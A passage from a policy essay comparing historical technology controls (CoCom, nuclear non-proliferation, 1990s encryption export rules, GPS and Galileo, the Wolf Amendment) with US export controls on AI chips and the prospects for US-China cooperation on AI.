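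Even though members had a vote, they cheated when they saw others cheating. Toshiba had turned down Soviet requests for its machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar ones. The United States, which wanted the strictest embargo, made about half of all requests for exceptions between 1971 and 1975. *Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts that such problems will be worse with China, because America's allies trade far more with China than they did with the Soviet Union and see it as less of a threat. It also finds that control lists tend to grow over time. A former Biden administration official recalled fighting "every day" to keep the list of controlled technologies small.

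### The nuclear bargain

The United States and the Soviet Union both supported nuclear controls, and they led the drafting of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) during their arms race. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

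Vaynman and Volpe think states could accept inspections of nuclear plants because the plants are separate from most of the economy and army, so inspectors learn little else. West German officials feared in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But they also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, since that made an attack less likely.

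In 1974 India, which had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Rivals can therefore work together to deny other countries a technology, even while they compete in it.

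States subject to the controls were much less happy. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, published an essay called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, and "nuclear apartheid" became shorthand for the complaint that the treaty divided the world into permanent classes. Developing countries that had joined the treaty protested that the suppliers were withholding technology the treaty had promised them. The controls divided allies too. West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil plants for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, and refused to cancel the sale when President Carter pressed it to. Brazil also began a secret enrichment programme and didn't join the treaty until 1998.

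Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its main export restriction, although India still hadn't signed the treaty. The exemption improved relations with India, but it also showed other states that an important enough country can stay out of the treaty until the rules change.

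Several proposals for a chip treaty copy the nuclear model, and in one respect AI is easier to control, because its supply chain is more concentrated. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers, whereas one to three companies dominate many stages of the AI supply chain.

The bigger difference is that China is a target of the chip controls, not a partner in them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby argued that Washington had to either treat China as the main danger and deny it chips, or recruit it to help keep powerful AI from terrorists and rogue states. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, replied that officials had considered joint control and rejected it because they believed the United States could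 keep a lasting lead and didn't expect China to cooperate in good faith. In his account, Chinese officials see arms control as a tool the Americans used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War.

McGuire's answer is unusually direct evidence that American officials knew they were giving up a possible form of cooperation, even if they thought it had no chance. They may have been right, but nobody found out because they chose not to pursue it. Mallaby had recently met Chinese academics and executives who were debating how to keep AI models in line with human intentions, and he thought they were readier to talk than Washington assumes. McGuire noted that China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. That delay is discouraging for anyone who wants an AI agreement soon, but it also shows that a government can reject a regime for decades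 and later join it.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Until 1996 American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could generally export software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of ordinary workstations.

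Stronger encryption software was already available abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters later published the program's source code as a printed book, which the export rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

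American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. The Clinton administration offered to allow exports of stronger encryption if companies gave the authorities a way to recover the keys, but it couldn't persuade the leading industrial countries to endorse this. In January 2000 it removed most export restrictions on consumer encryption.

We can't learn from the US controls on encryption whether export controls prevent agreement with a rival, because no such agreement was at stake. The controls caused mild strain with allies, partly because allied companies could sell what American companies couldn't. They also did some lasting harm to security. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using weak export-grade keys, because programmers had never removed support for them.

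Published AI models resemble PGP in that nobody can recall the copies. But PGP ran on any home computer, while the largest open-weight models need dozens of expensive chips. A government that controls the chips therefore keeps some influence over who can use a published model well, at least until smaller models can do the same work. The 2026 order on Anthropic's models differs from both cases because the company had never released the weights.

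### GPS and Galileo

The American armed forces run the Global Positioning System (GPS), and for years they deliberately limited its civilian signal to an accuracy of about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, but the United States kept the ability to deny the signal in a particular region. European governments had grown dependent on a free service that a foreign military could switch off. In 2002 the European Union approved Galileo, its own satellite navigation system.

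The Pentagon opposed Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers to warn of problems for NATO. The main technical dispute was over a planned Galileo signal that overlapped in frequency with a new American military signal. The Americans couldn't jam the Galileo signal in wartime without disrupting their own. The two sides settled this in 2004 by separating the signals and agreeing on a common design for civilian ones. Phones now use Galileo and GPS together and find their position more reliably.

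So the possibility of losing access to GPS, without any actual cut-off, led European allies to spend billions of euros on a substitute, Galileo. Cooperation continued, and Europeans may have found it easier to agree with Washington once they had a system to bargain over. China, which had joined Galileo as a partner in 2003, went on to complete its own BeiDou system. Although the United States and China were rivals with separate systems, their officials agreed in 2017 that the civilian signals of GPS and BeiDou should work together.

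AI is much harder to duplicate than satellite navigation, which limits Galileo's value as a model for countries that fear losing access to American AI. Galileo took fourteen years to go from approval to its first services, and it could take that long because the task hardly changed. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the cost of leading-edge AI grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year. Even at the low end, matching the frontier would cost 32 times as much after five years. Allies that want their own alternative to American AI will probably have to settle for one well behind the frontier.

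### The Wolf Amendment

In 2011 Congress barred NASA from using its money to work bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies, unless a law specifically authorised it. Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman who wrote the provision, cited concerns about spying and human rights. Congress has kept the ban in later spending laws, which allow exceptions if NASA certifies that a project won't transfer sensitive technology or involve officials linked to human rights abuses.

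The Wolf Amendment is the clearest case of a security measure stopping joint science, because it restricts meetings and projects rather than goods. NASA also applied the law more broadly than its text required. In 2013 it barred Chinese nationals from a conference in California on planets outside the solar system, and several scientists announced a boycott. Wolf himself said the law didn't cover such a meeting, and NASA reversed the decision.

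Some cooperation continued despite the restrictions. NASA shared with China its observations of the site where a Chinese spacecraft landed on the far side of the Moon in 2019. In 2021, NASA and China's space agency exchanged data so that their Mars orbiters wouldn't collide. After China offered foreign scientists samples from its 2020 Moon mission, NASA told Congress that researchers it funded could apply. Two American universities were among the recipients that China announced in 2025.

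The ban didn't stop China's own space programme. China launched its first small space laboratory five months after the amendment passed, landed a rover on Mars in 2021 and completed a permanent space station in 2022. The ban didn't cause that programme either. China had adopted a plan for a station in 1992 and approved the present one in 2010. It was already outside the International Space Station, so the amendment mainly removed the chance that it would join later. European astronauts trained with Chinese colleagues in 2017, so America's partners did not feel bound to copy the ban, and it caused no serious quarrel with them.

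American law has no equivalent ban for AI. NASA's experience suggests that a ban on contact would harm safety research more directly than a ban on selling chips, and that exceptions for data exchange can preserve some of the most useful contacts.

### Conditions that separated the cases

| Control | Offered in return | Could others copy the item? | Allies' say | Could others check limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
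| CoCom | Very little | Slowly, helped by theft | A vote each, but none on the pipeline order | Yes, for many weapons |
| Nuclear | Civilian technology and a promise of disarmament | At great cost | Strong for suppliers, weak for others | Yes, with inspectors |
| Encryption | Very little | Almost at once | They could refuse to match it | No |
| GPS | A free civilian signal | In over a decade, for billions | None over denial | There was no limit to check |
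| Wolf Amendment | Nothing | China already had its own programme | None | NASA could check its own projects |
| AI chips | Sales of some chips, but not for restraint | Slowly | Some, under pressure | Chips more easily than their use |

Five cases that differ in many ways are too few to isolate the effect of any one condition, but some comparisons are still informative. The allies that kept CoCom going defied the pipeline order while still members. The Soviet threat was as serious as ever, so the most likely explanation is that the allies had no say in the order. The superpowers agreed on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons. CoCom restricted Soviet purchases throughout, so the superpowers' ability to verify compliance explains that difference better than the embargo does.

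How easily a technology can be copied seems to affect how long controls on it last more than whether governments cooperate. Encryption controls collapsed within a decade. Advanced chips are far harder to copy than software, which gives Washington more time. But China is much better than the Soviet Union was at turning foreign technology into its own products. Soviet factories often obtained Western equipment but failed to build on it.

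Offering something in return matters most when the state being denied technology has to act, for example by admitting inspectors. CoCom could work without Soviet consent because it only restricted sales by Western companies. A limit on AI training would need China to open its data centres to inspectors, which makes it closer to nuclear non-proliferation. Governments that gave up the bomb received a right to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build one either. Washington has made China no comparable public offer on AI.
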